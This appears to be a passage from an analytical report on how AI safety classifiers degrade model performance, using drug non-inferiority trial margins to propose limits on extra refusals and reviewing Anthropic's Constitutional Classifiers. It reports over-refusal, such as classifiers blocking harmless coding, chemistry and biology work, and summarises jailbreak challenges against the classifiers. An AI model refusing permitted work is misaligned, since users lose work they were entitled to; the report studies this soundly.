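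Longer tasks make scoring harder still, because safeguards can bring in another model partway through. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on professional work that experts had already completed, such as preparing financial workbooks or machining instructions. Fable 5 fully passed 22.0% of the tasks, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those on which the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8.

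The diverted tasks leaned towards science and may have been harder for any model, so the 5.2-point gap between those two groups is not a reliable measure of how much the fallback lowered performance. The published numbers also don't quite fit together. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If those were the diverted tasks, the overall score would be about 21.0%, so the three scores must be based on a different count. Fable 5 was still about a point behind GPT-5.5 on the tasks that were not diverted, which suggests that diversion did not explain all of its deficit.

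Mercor, a company that builds tests of professional work, provides the cleanest outside comparison of Fable 5 before and after Anthropic redeployed it with an added classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often. Mercor tested the June release in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and repeated its tests on the redeployed version in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. The score on its software-engineering test fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks in diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score for connecting software components fell by only 2 points. On a separate test of law, banking and consulting work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 before.

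A before-and-after comparison uses the same tasks both times, which is its great advantage over comparing answered tasks with diverted ones. Anthropic may have changed something else between the two releases, but performance fell where one would expect a stricter cybersecurity classifier to reduce it.

### Delay, computing cost and user ratings

A safeguard can slow a product down without refusing anything. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how screening works on the later model Claude Opus 5. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which checks both the request and the answer. This adds a little computation to every request and much more to the few that are passed on.

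An average can also hide long delays on a few requests. Suppose the detector takes 10 milliseconds on every request and the second model takes another second on 2% of them. The average delay is then 30 milliseconds, which nobody would notice, but one request in fifty takes more than a second longer. A company that limits delay needs to say whether the limit applies to the average or to the slowest few per cent of requests.

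Refusals also waste work that the customer may have paid for. The biology-software company LatchBio tested the later model Fable 5.1 in more than 10,000 attempts at LatchBio's tasks. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the analysis had begun. In the median case, the model had already issued four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers charge for text). UK AISI notes that Anthropic bills for attempts that its classifiers stop partway and, for some subjects, for attempts they stop before any answer appears. UK AISI's cost estimates leave out the charges for attempts stopped before any answer, because the fallback response does not show which subject triggered the block.

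LatchBio also found that a model's refusal rate depended on the software running it. On one biology test, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code.

A low cost per task can also mislead. In *DISCERN*, a benchmark of biological data analysis (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 cost $0.59 per assigned task and Opus 5 cost $1.34. But Fable 5 refused many of its tasks, and a refusal costs little. When the researchers substituted Opus 5's results for the refused tasks, the cost per task rose to $1.17.

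User ratings cover qualities that the other measures miss, such as whether a refusal was polite or whether the fallback's answer was good enough. Evidence from everyday work can also rank models differently than an exam does. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reported that Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on Agent Arena, a benchmark based on real-world tasks, but trailed it on Agents' Last Exam. Ratings don't reliably show losses in a small group, though, because a few hundred unhappy biologists barely affect an average over millions of people. A user who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the answer may also conclude that the product is not very good.

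### Scores with and without the safeguards

The Fable 5 results started a dispute about which score should count. Artificial Analysis reasonably included the fallback answers, because customers who enable the fallback receive them. Okonkwo and colleagues left refusals out because they wanted to measure the model's medical knowledge. Counting refusals as failures shows what a customer gets without the fallback, but it confuses caution with lack of knowledge. UK AISI warns that a refusal typically scores zero, which makes it "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

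Scoring Fable 5 either with or without its classifiers can misrepresent the product customers use. Ordinary customers could not buy the model without them, so a score for the bare model would overstate the performance they received. A score with the classifiers on can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts them, even if the model stays the same.

Huang and colleagues handled the problem by publishing coverage, the share of tasks each score was based on. Fable 5 averaged 76.1 out of 100 on generating hypotheses, the highest of any model they tested, but they left it out of the ranking because that average covered only 9.1% of the tasks. They also simulated a service that tried Fable 5 first and used Opus 5 for the tasks Fable 5 refused. The service scored 74.9 overall, slightly below Opus 5's 75.6 on its own, so a laboratory would have gained nothing in quality on this kind of work by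 trying Fable 5 first.

The argument for publishing scores from both before and after safeguards are added began with dangerous abilities. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the first test shows what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards work. A model that gives no dangerous help might lack the knowledge or might be declining to share it, and a model that is declining needs much more protection against theft and tampering. The researchers reviewed company practice and found that few developers reported both results, though OpenAI did in its report on o1.

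The same reasoning applies to useful abilities. A score of 56% in science could come from a weak model or from a strong one behind a strict classifier. A customer would do best to replace the weak model, but might keep the strong one and apply for an exemption. The developer also needs the scores with and without the classifier, because the difference between them on the same tasks is the capability regression.

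Reporting both can be difficult in practice. Some developers teach a model to refuse during the same training that makes it useful, so no earlier version without safeguards exists. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the developer build a "helpful-only" version for testing. Outside testers usually can't obtain such a version, so they rely on the company's own figures for half of the comparison. Testing the version with safeguards may also come with conditions. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because that would have exposed its private questions.

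Outsiders can still publish two scores for the product as sold, one with the fallback and one that counts every diverted task as a failure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) does this for the model released in September 2026. Counting diverted tasks as failures lowers the general index only from 67.87% to 66.85%, but it lowers the score on SRE Bench, where the fallback helped with 195 of 262 tasks, from 22.90% to 10.69%. By then Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, so a tester who relied on the June results would have described a different classifier.

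## Setting the largest loss that will be accepted

Once a company can measure how much a safety fix reduces performance, it can decide in advance the largest loss it will accept. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks set no such limit, but drug developers routinely have to set a similar one for non-inferiority trials. When a good treatment already exists for a deadly disease, it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. The new drug doesn't have to work better, because a slightly weaker effect may be acceptable if the drug is safer, cheaper or easier to take. A safety fix similarly gives up some performance in exchange for safety.

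The fullest official account of how to choose the margin is *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can be sold in the United States.

### M1 and M2

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect the existing drug can be relied on to have, compared with a placebo. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. If a new drug might fall short of the existing one by as much as M1, it might not work at all. M2 can never be larger than M1 and is usually smaller, because people with a serious illness should not lose most of a proven benefit.

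To set M1, researchers pool the earlier trials that compared the existing drug with a placebo and calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the true effect that fit the data reasonably well. They normally use the low end of that range as M1. Similarly, FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), an international guideline for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, caps the margin at the smallest effect that the existing drug would reliably have in the planned trial. Researchers must choose the margin before the trial starts.

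M2, the largest loss that will be accepted, depends on a judgement about how bad that loss would be for patients. A stricter M2 makes sense if treatment failure means death, and a looser one makes sense if the new drug has fewer serious side effects.

FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that an existing drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points, with a low estimate of 2.1 points, which became M1. Officials decided that a new drug could lose no more than half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. A trial then ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and FDA approved reteplase. A smaller increase, of up to about ten deaths per thousand patients, was still possible.

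The drug's sponsor, usually its manufacturer, proposes the margin. According to *New Drug Approval* (2010), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, sponsors can ask FDA to review a proposed margin before the trial begins. They don't have to follow FDA's advice, but FDA later decides whether the evidence is good enough for approval. A company that would profit from a generous margin therefore can't approve its own choice. At OpenAI or Anthropic, the same executives could set a regression limit and decide whether a fix had met it.

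GAO examined 18 drugs that FDA had approved based on non-inferiority trials. Most of the margins were between 5 and 20 percentage points, and the most common was 10. FDA disagreed with the margin, or with the sponsor's justification for it, in trials of three of the drugs. It still approved all three after finding other evidence in the data that they worked. The trial of one of them, the antifungal drug Noxafil, had a poorly explained margin of 15 points, but the drug was at most three points less effective than the existing treatment.

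### Testing whether the loss is small enough

Suppose earlier trials show that an existing drug lowers the death rate by at least 3 percentage points, so M1 is 3. Doctors decide that a new drug must keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 is 1.5. In the new trial, the death rate is 0.5 points higher with the new drug than with the old one, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.4 to 1.4. (A negative loss would mean that the new drug was better.) The whole interval lies below 1.5, so the new drug passes.

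A drug whose true loss equals the margin has only about a 2.5% chance of passing this test. The table applies the same margins to other invented results.

| Observed loss (points) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 | Passes |
| 0 | −1.8 to 1.8 | Fails, because the trial was too imprecise |
| 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.4 | Passes, although the new drug is worse |
| 2.0 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Fails, although the new drug has some effect |
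| 2.5 | 1.6 to 3.4 | Fails, and the new drug may have no effect |

The drug in the second row looked exactly as good as the old one but failed because the trial could not rule out a loss of 1.8 points. The drug in the third row is almost certainly worse than the old one, but by an amount doctors had agreed to accept.

FDA is strict about M1 and more flexible about M2. If a sponsor had to rule out losing 50% of the old drug's effect but could rule out only a 52% loss, FDA might accept the result, because the new drug would still clearly work.

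Since the new trial has no placebo group, it can't show whether the existing drug worked as well as before. Researchers have to assume that it did, which is called the constancy assumption. This assumption can fail when medical care improves. In the streptokinase trials, the death rate on placebo fell over time, so the drug had fewer deaths to prevent, and a fixed M1 of 2.1 points would eventually have been too generous. For later drugs of this type, FDA set the margin as a ratio of death rates, which seemed more stable.

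### The same test for an AI safety fix

An AI company could apply this test to refusals. Suppose its current model refuses 1% of harmless requests, and the company will accept an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points. It assigns conversations at random to the current version and the fixed version, has reviewers pick out the harmless ones, and compares the two refusal rates. If each conversation counts as one request, the approximate number of harmless conversations it needs for each version is

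*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* + *b*)² / *L*²

Here *p* is the refusal rate (0.01) and *L* is the limit (0.005). Setting *a* to 1.645 gives a 5% risk of passing a fix whose true loss equals the limit, and setting *b* to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing a fix that causes no extra refusals. The result is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 6.18 / 0.000025, or about 4,900 conversations per version. With the FDA's usual 2.5% risk instead of 5%, the company would need about 6,200.

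Tightening the limit sharply increases the number of conversations needed because *L* is squared. A limit of 0.1 points is five times stricter, so it requires 25 times as many, or about 122,000 per version.

These figures assume that the fix causes no extra refusals, which is optimistic for a stricter filter. If the fix's true effect were to raise the refusal rate by 0.25 points, the company would need about 22,000 conversations per version to have the same 80% chance of showing that the increase was below 0.5 points. A company that wants to approve such a fix has to run a larger test, set a looser limit or improve the fix.

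Drug researchers face the same pressure. FDA acknowledges that sponsors of large heart-disease trials are seldom asked to preserve more than half of the old drug's effect, even where a stricter margin would be medically reasonable, because it would make the trials too large to run. A company running a popular AI service could collect 122,000 conversations quickly, so it has less excuse for a loose limit, although paying people to judge which conversations are harmless could still be costly.

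Small groups of users are harder to protect. If biology students account for 1% of conversations, the company would need about 490,000 harmless conversations per version to get 4,900 from those students. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, so the company would need more if a few heavy users supplied many of them.

The company must also decide whether its limit is absolute or relative. An increase of 0.5 percentage points in the refusal rate means 50% more refusals for users whose rate was 1%, but 5% more for users whose rate was 10%. Antibiotic trials commonly use absolute margins of 10 to 15 points. For an antibiotic that cures 95% of patients, a 10-point loss would triple the share who are not cured, from 5% to 15%.

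Refusal rates have no obvious equivalent of M1, but task scores can have one in the model's lead over the next best option. Customers choose a model partly for that lead, and a fix that removed all of it would leave them no reason to prefer the model on that task. Mercor measured a fall of roughly 10 points in Claude Fable 5's software-engineering score, about half of the 20-point lead the model had held at launch. Under a rule that required a fix to preserve half of the lead, that result would have been borderline before any allowance for measurement error.

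### Why "no significant increase" proves little

A company might report that a fix caused no statistically significant increase in refusals. This means only that the data are compatible with no increase. If the test was small, the data may also be compatible with a large increase.

Suppose the company tries 500 harmless conversations on each version. The old version refuses 5 of them (1%) and the new one refuses 9 (1.8%). The increase is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.7 to 2.3, so it is not statistically significant. But the true refusal rate could have more than tripled, and the fix clearly fails a limit of 0.5 points. With a test of this size, the company would miss a real doubling of refusals more often than not.

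A very large test can produce the opposite result. With a million conversations per version, an increase from 10,000 refusals before the fix to 10,500 after it would be highly statistically significant. The interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.08 percentage points, far below the limit, so the company could accept the fix while admitting that it made the product slightly worse.

A company that relies on "no significant increase" therefore gains from running a small test. With a non-inferiority margin, a small test usually fails, so the company has an incentive to collect enough data. That incentive exists only if the company sets the margin in advance, because once it has the results it can always pick a margin just above the loss it found. The FDA does not accept non-inferiority claims when the sponsor chose the margin afterwards.

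One weakness of non-inferiority tests is that mistakes often make them easier to pass. If patients skip their pills or researchers record outcomes badly, the two drugs look more alike than they are. In an example from *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, having 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment can raise the chance of wrongly passing a drug from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In an AI company's test, a routing error that sent some of the new version's conversations to the old version would have a similar effect.

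Another danger is that the test couldn't have detected a difference at all. *Through the looking glass* explains that when a trial shows one treatment is better than another, the result itself is evidence that the trial could detect a difference, but a successful non-inferiority trial provides no such evidence. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has therefore suggested including a placebo group wherever that is ethical.

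An AI company could easily run into this problem with the older over-refusal test sets, which are so nearly saturated that two versions might both refuse almost nothing. The company could guard against this by also testing a third version with a deliberately overstrict filter. If the test can't distinguish that version from the others, a pass means very little.

### How small accepted losses add up

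If ten fixes each reduce a model's remaining performance by 1%, the model keeps 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of its original performance, even though each fix meets a 1% limit. Refusals can build up too. Ten fixes that each add 0.4 percentage points would raise a refusal rate from 1% to 5%, even though each is within a limit of 0.5 percentage points.

Drug researchers use the term biocreep for what happens when a slightly weaker drug passes a trial and becomes the standard for the next trial, where a still weaker drug may pass. After enough rounds, regulators could approve a drug that is no better than a placebo. If each new drug lost half of its predecessor's effect, a benefit of 3 points would shrink to less than 0.4 after three rounds. That exact sequence is unlikely because a drug that loses the full margin allowed rarely passes, but drugs with smaller losses pass more easily.

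It is hard to tell whether biocreep happens in practice. GAO found no evidence of it among the 18 approvals it examined, and FDA officials told the auditors that sponsors would most likely keep using the original comparison drug in later trials unless the newer one proved superior. These findings are reassuring about FDA's procedures, but GAO reviewed how the trials were designed and did not measure how well the drugs worked against a placebo. It acknowledged that without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much effectiveness has declined.

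*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) used simulations to look for the conditions that cause bio-creep. Each series began with a drug that had beaten a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs. To pass, a new drug had to preserve half of the current standard's effect. If it passed and also appeared better than the standard, it replaced the standard.

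Biocreep was rare when each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In most settings, a drug with little or no effect won approval in fewer than 1% of the series, and the highest rate was 6%. When the share of patients who could benefit from the drugs fell steadily, the highest rate rose to 16.3%, and larger trials reduced it only to 10.2%.

The choice of new drugs also mattered. In one setting with falling benefits, no ineffective drug was approved when the new drugs had the same average quality throughout. When each new drug was slightly worse, on average, than the current standard, ineffective drugs were approved in 23% of the series. The second case resembles a company whose engineers always start from the latest restricted version of a model and add another restriction.

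Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, studied milder losses. They collected the margins from 174 real trials and used simulations to estimate how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the old one. In the median trial, the chance was 56%. This estimate depends heavily on which treatments researchers choose to test. It assumed that 69% of the new treatments were worse to begin with, and when Gladstone and Vach assumed that only half were, an average of 36% of the treatments that passed were worse. "Worse" here includes very small differences, so the study doesn't show that most of these treatments were bad, but it does suggest that typical margins are rather weak at filtering out slightly inferior ones.

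*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that manufacturers often tested stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, with wide margins even when the new stent had no clear advantage to compensate for a loss. If each generation is tested only against the last, effectiveness can slip every time. The review also reports that the designers of dissolving stents expected fewer late blood clots and a shorter course of medication, but those advantages sometimes failed to appear, or patients did worse than with ordinary stents. A non-inferiority test measures only the loss, so a company that accepts a loss for the sake of a safety fix needs separate evidence that the fix prevents harm.

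The usual remedy for biocreep is to keep comparing with a fixed baseline. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends tying margins at least partly to the original placebo trials of the comparison drug. Another approach is to test all the options at once. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for treatment courses of different lengths, so researchers don't have to shorten the course step by step and compare each version with the last. An AI company could likewise test several strictness settings of a filter against the same starting version.

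A fixed baseline is easier to maintain in software than in medicine. A company can save January's model and run it on December's requests to measure how well it performs now, whereas drug researchers have to assume that an old drug still works as it once did. If the January model lacks safeguards that the company now considers essential, the company can run it without sending its answers to users.

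A cumulative limit becomes harder to test as the total increase approaches it. Suppose the company allows a total increase of 0.5 points over January's 1% refusal rate, and the true increase from fixes so far is 0.4 points. The company would need about 147,000 harmless conversations per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the total is still within the limit. The next fix might then have to wait until engineers had made an earlier one more precise.

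### Disputes over M2

The main criticism of non-inferiority margins is that M2 is a value judgement expressed as a number. Statistics can show how likely it is that a new drug causes ten extra deaths per thousand patients, but not whether its other advantages make up for them. Drug companies complained that FDA's 2010 draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively". Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the final version contained no new definition.

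Regulators largely concede that setting the margin involves a value judgement. FDA calls M2 a matter of clinical judgement, and EMA holds that no rule can cover all clinical situations. Their defence is that sponsors must justify the judgement and make it before they know who will benefit from it. M1, which is based on evidence, also caps M2. Without a stated margin, somebody would still have to make a value judgement, after seeing the results, about whether the loss was tolerable.

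More people can share the judgement. European regulators have discussed surveying experts to set the margin, according to *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*. Sidi, Stockton and Harel (2024), in *Non-inferiority Clinical Trials*, suggest treating the margin as missing information instead of a known number. For an AI safety fix, a survey could include both the users who would face more refusals and the people the fix is supposed to protect. A company that published the range of answers would at least show how much depended on its choice.

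Another objection is that M2 makes FDA stricter than the law requires. U.S. law requires a drug to be effective to win approval, but not to be as effective as its competitors. FDA replies, relying on a 1995 policy statement, that a less effective drug can endanger patients when the disease is life-threatening or could cause irreversible harm, and can endanger others when the disease is contagious. This reasoning supports strict limits more strongly when the loss could itself hurt people, as when an AI model refuses urgent medical questions, than when the loss is merely annoying.

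EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in Europe's drug industry, argued in its comments on FDA's draft that M2 could block useful drugs, including some that were truly superior. This can happen when a drug causes no loss but the trial is too small to rule one out. EFSPI also said that the same data could show a drug to be both inferior and non-inferior, as in the third row of the earlier table.

Both verdicts can be true because a drug can be worse than another without being unacceptably worse. A good drug may be blocked, but sponsors can reduce that risk by running larger trials. FDA's willingness to overlook a narrow miss on M2 also reduces it, although sponsors have less reason to take a limit seriously if officials sometimes waive it. An AI company that wanted the same flexibility could state in advance how narrow a miss it would excuse, and for what kind of benefit.

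## Choosing how strict an AI filter or safety training should be

Once a company has decided how much performance it will give up, its engineers have to turn that decision into settings, and how they do so depends on the kind of safety fix. A filter runs outside the model and screens requests or answers, and engineers can make it stricter or looser by changing one number. Safety training changes the model itself, so it can also affect performance on subjects unrelated to safety, such as mathematics.

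### From a score to a decision

A classifier usually gives each request a score, often between 0 and 1, and the system blocks any request that scores above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

A filter that checks a model's answers may apply its cut-off many times to a single answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a filter built at Anthropic that rescored each answer after every token and stopped it as soon as a score was too high. The longer the answer, the more chances the filter had to make a mistake. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), averaged recent scores so that one odd word was less likely to stop a harmless answer.

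### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C* the cost of blocking a harmless request and *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Allowing the request is a mistake only if it is harmful, so its expected cost is *pH*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

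*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the underlying principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the cut-off in this form.

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as allowing a harmful one, the system should block any request that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 0.1%, and the system should block some requests that are almost 99.9% likely to be harmless. The same reasoning can justify a wide safety margin like the one Anthropic chose for Claude Fable 5.

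The rule works only with calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. Calibration means that about one in a thousand requests scored at 0.1% is harmful. Many classifiers rank requests sensibly but aren't calibrated, often because their training data contained a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives a request a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one real request in 100,000 is harmful, multiplying those odds by 1 to 99,999 gives a true probability of harm of about 0.1%.

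Instead of using the formula, engineers can try many cut-offs on test data and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind did something similar for a Gemini filter meant to block cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They chose the cut-off with the lowest weighted sum of error rates. The weights were 50 for blocking ordinary harmless traffic, 5 for missing attacks, and 2 for blocking harmless requests that resembled attacks.

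These weights count a percentage point of wrongly blocked ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a percentage point of missed attacks. But harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, so if one request in 100,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as 10,000 wrong blocks of ordinary traffic. The low weight on lookalike requests puts more of the loss on people whose legitimate questions sound suspicious, such as security professionals.

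### When harmful requests are rare

A service might receive 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it makes 95 correct blocks and about 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of the blocks are correct. A company that suspended every blocked user would mostly suspend innocent people. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

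The filter may still be worth having if a missed harm is bad enough. The table shows the same hypothetical filter at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Extra wrong blocks for each extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 1,000 | 12.5 (compared with no filter) |
| 0.5 | 95 | 10,000 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 100,000 | 22,500 |

The middle setting stops 95 harmful requests, and the strictest stops 99. The strictest setting makes about 1,000 wrong blocks for each harmful request it stops, but stopping the last four adds 22,500 wrong blocks per request. The strictest setting therefore makes sense only if a missed harm is at least 22,500 times as bad as a wrong block. The middle setting is best if the ratio is between 600 and 22,500.

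The scores in this example are clearly not probabilities. Of the roughly 9,000 requests that scored between 0.5 and 0.9, only 15 (0.17%) were harmful. An engineer who treated the scores as probabilities would set the cut-off far too low. For example, if a missed harm were as bad as 999 wrong blocks, the formula would give a cut-off of 0.001, but 0.5 is the best of the three settings in the table.

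### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's safeguards that work on nearly all harmful questions in a field. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Engineers use language models to turn the list into many example conversations, then train the classifiers on them. In the first versions, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

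The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues prioritized protection when choosing its design and cut-offs, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They acknowledged that this rate was impractically high. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak.

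They then improved the method by greatly expanding the list of harmless topics, using more training data, resetting the cut-offs and building the classifiers from a smaller, cheaper model. On the same weapons topics, the improved system refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer of the attacks recorded in the earlier challenge succeeded against it. The comparison probably favours the new system, because participants had designed those attacks against the old one. Still, engineers can't normally reduce both kinds of error just by moving a cut-off, so most of this gain must have come from better classifiers.

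The paper's main results are for a version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's engineers used numerical regression limits, at least for tuning this version. They chose cut-offs that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives within several caps. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On single questions from WildChat, the rate itself could be at most 5%.

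This version blocked more than 95% of synthetic attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased the refusal rate in live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people tried to break it, and one found a universal jailbreak.

Users with chemistry questions lost more than the average user. The model alone refused 3.6% of a sample of users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also blocked 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, but only 1.5% of the easier ones in MMLU. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. Some of the loss therefore came from the classifiers' poor performance on chemistry, which a better classifier could fix, rather than from how strict Anthropic wanted to be.

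### Was the rise in refusals statistically significant?

When Anthropic announced *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it described the 0.38-point rise in the refusal rate, equal to 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, as not statistically significant.

If the results with and without the classifiers came from two separate samples, the statistical significance of the rise in refusals would depend on how often the model refused without the classifiers. If that rate were 1%, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would run from about −0.05 to 0.8 percentage points, so the rise would not be significant. If it were 0.5%, the interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.7 points, and the rise would be significant.

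But the researchers appear to have tested both systems on the same 5,000 conversations, and a filter can only add refusals. If the model's own answers stayed the same, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, and chance is not a plausible explanation. The interval would then be about 0.23 to 0.59 points. If the model wrote new answers for each test, some refusals would have appeared or disappeared by chance, but about 95 conversations would have had to change outcome before a net rise of 19 stopped being significant.

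The claim therefore seems to be either wrong or based on a comparison that ignored useful information. The result also didn't show that the rise was small. All three intervals extend above 0.5 points, so it would have failed a non-inferiority test with that margin. If the true rise was 0.38 points, the classifiers would cause 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million conversations.

### Screening in two stages

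After finding weaknesses in the older design, Cunningham and colleagues first replaced its two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with the request. Paid attackers found serious weaknesses in the new classifier about half as often, but it used 50% more computation than the older safeguards.

The researchers reduced the computation needed by screening conversations in two stages. A small classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one, which decides whether to refuse. Engineers can make the small classifier very sensitive without annoying users, because a flag only leads to a second check. It also needs to be very sensitive, because an attack it misses never reaches the larger classifier.

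In the first two-stage version, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average cost was therefore about 43% (33% + 10%) of the cost of using the large classifier on everything. More efficient software and newer models reduced the cost further.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. The model produces that activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

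| System | Computing used, compared with the older system | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage version | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimated that the final version of the filter would add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The 23.7% in the 2025 paper was relative to a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computing. The table's figure of 3.5% is a fairer measure of the saving because it compares the filters directly.

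The evidence that the final version also protects better is weaker. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in as many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the test questions between the two tests.

Google DeepMind's version of two-stage screening uses two cut-offs. The system uses the probe's result if the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a full language model. Kramár and colleagues found that using the language model in about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

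### Two refusal figures for the older system

Anthropic described the final version's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 percentage points reported in the 2025 paper. But Cunningham and colleagues list the older system at 0.073% in their own comparison, which would make the drop about 32%.

The two figures describe different versions of the older design, measured in different ways. Refusals rose by 0.38 points in a sample of 5,000 conversations after researchers added a chemical-weapons filter to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new implementation, which covered all four types of weapon and protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, refused 0.073% of live traffic in its first week. Engineers had set its cut-offs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a much tighter limit than the caps of 2025.

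So the older design was already refusing far less than 0.38% of traffic before Anthropic introduced two-stage screening. The final version's main achievement was screening traffic with little compute. It refused slightly more traffic than the first two-stage version, although the two figures come from different periods.

### "Deployment viability" as a limit

The 2025 paper said a safeguard had to be practical to deploy, but it gave no numerical thresholds. The safeguard had to use a reasonable amount of computing power, add only a reasonable delay, let users read answers while the model was still writing them, and produce few enough false positives that legitimate users would not be frustrated.

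The researchers' judgments give only a rough idea of the limit. Sharma and colleagues considered a 44% refusal rate impractical and 1.74% acceptable. They presented a 0.38-point rise in refusals with 23.7% more computing as viable, but a year later Cunningham and colleagues wrote that these two increases had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

It is reasonable to expect more of a safeguard once engineers know how to build a better one, but the word "viable" gave outsiders no way to predict which fixes Anthropic would accept. Both of the improved 2025 systems would have met a 2% limit on refusals and failed a 0.1% limit. The engineers were already using numerical caps to tune the classifiers, so the company could have published a cap for the product too.

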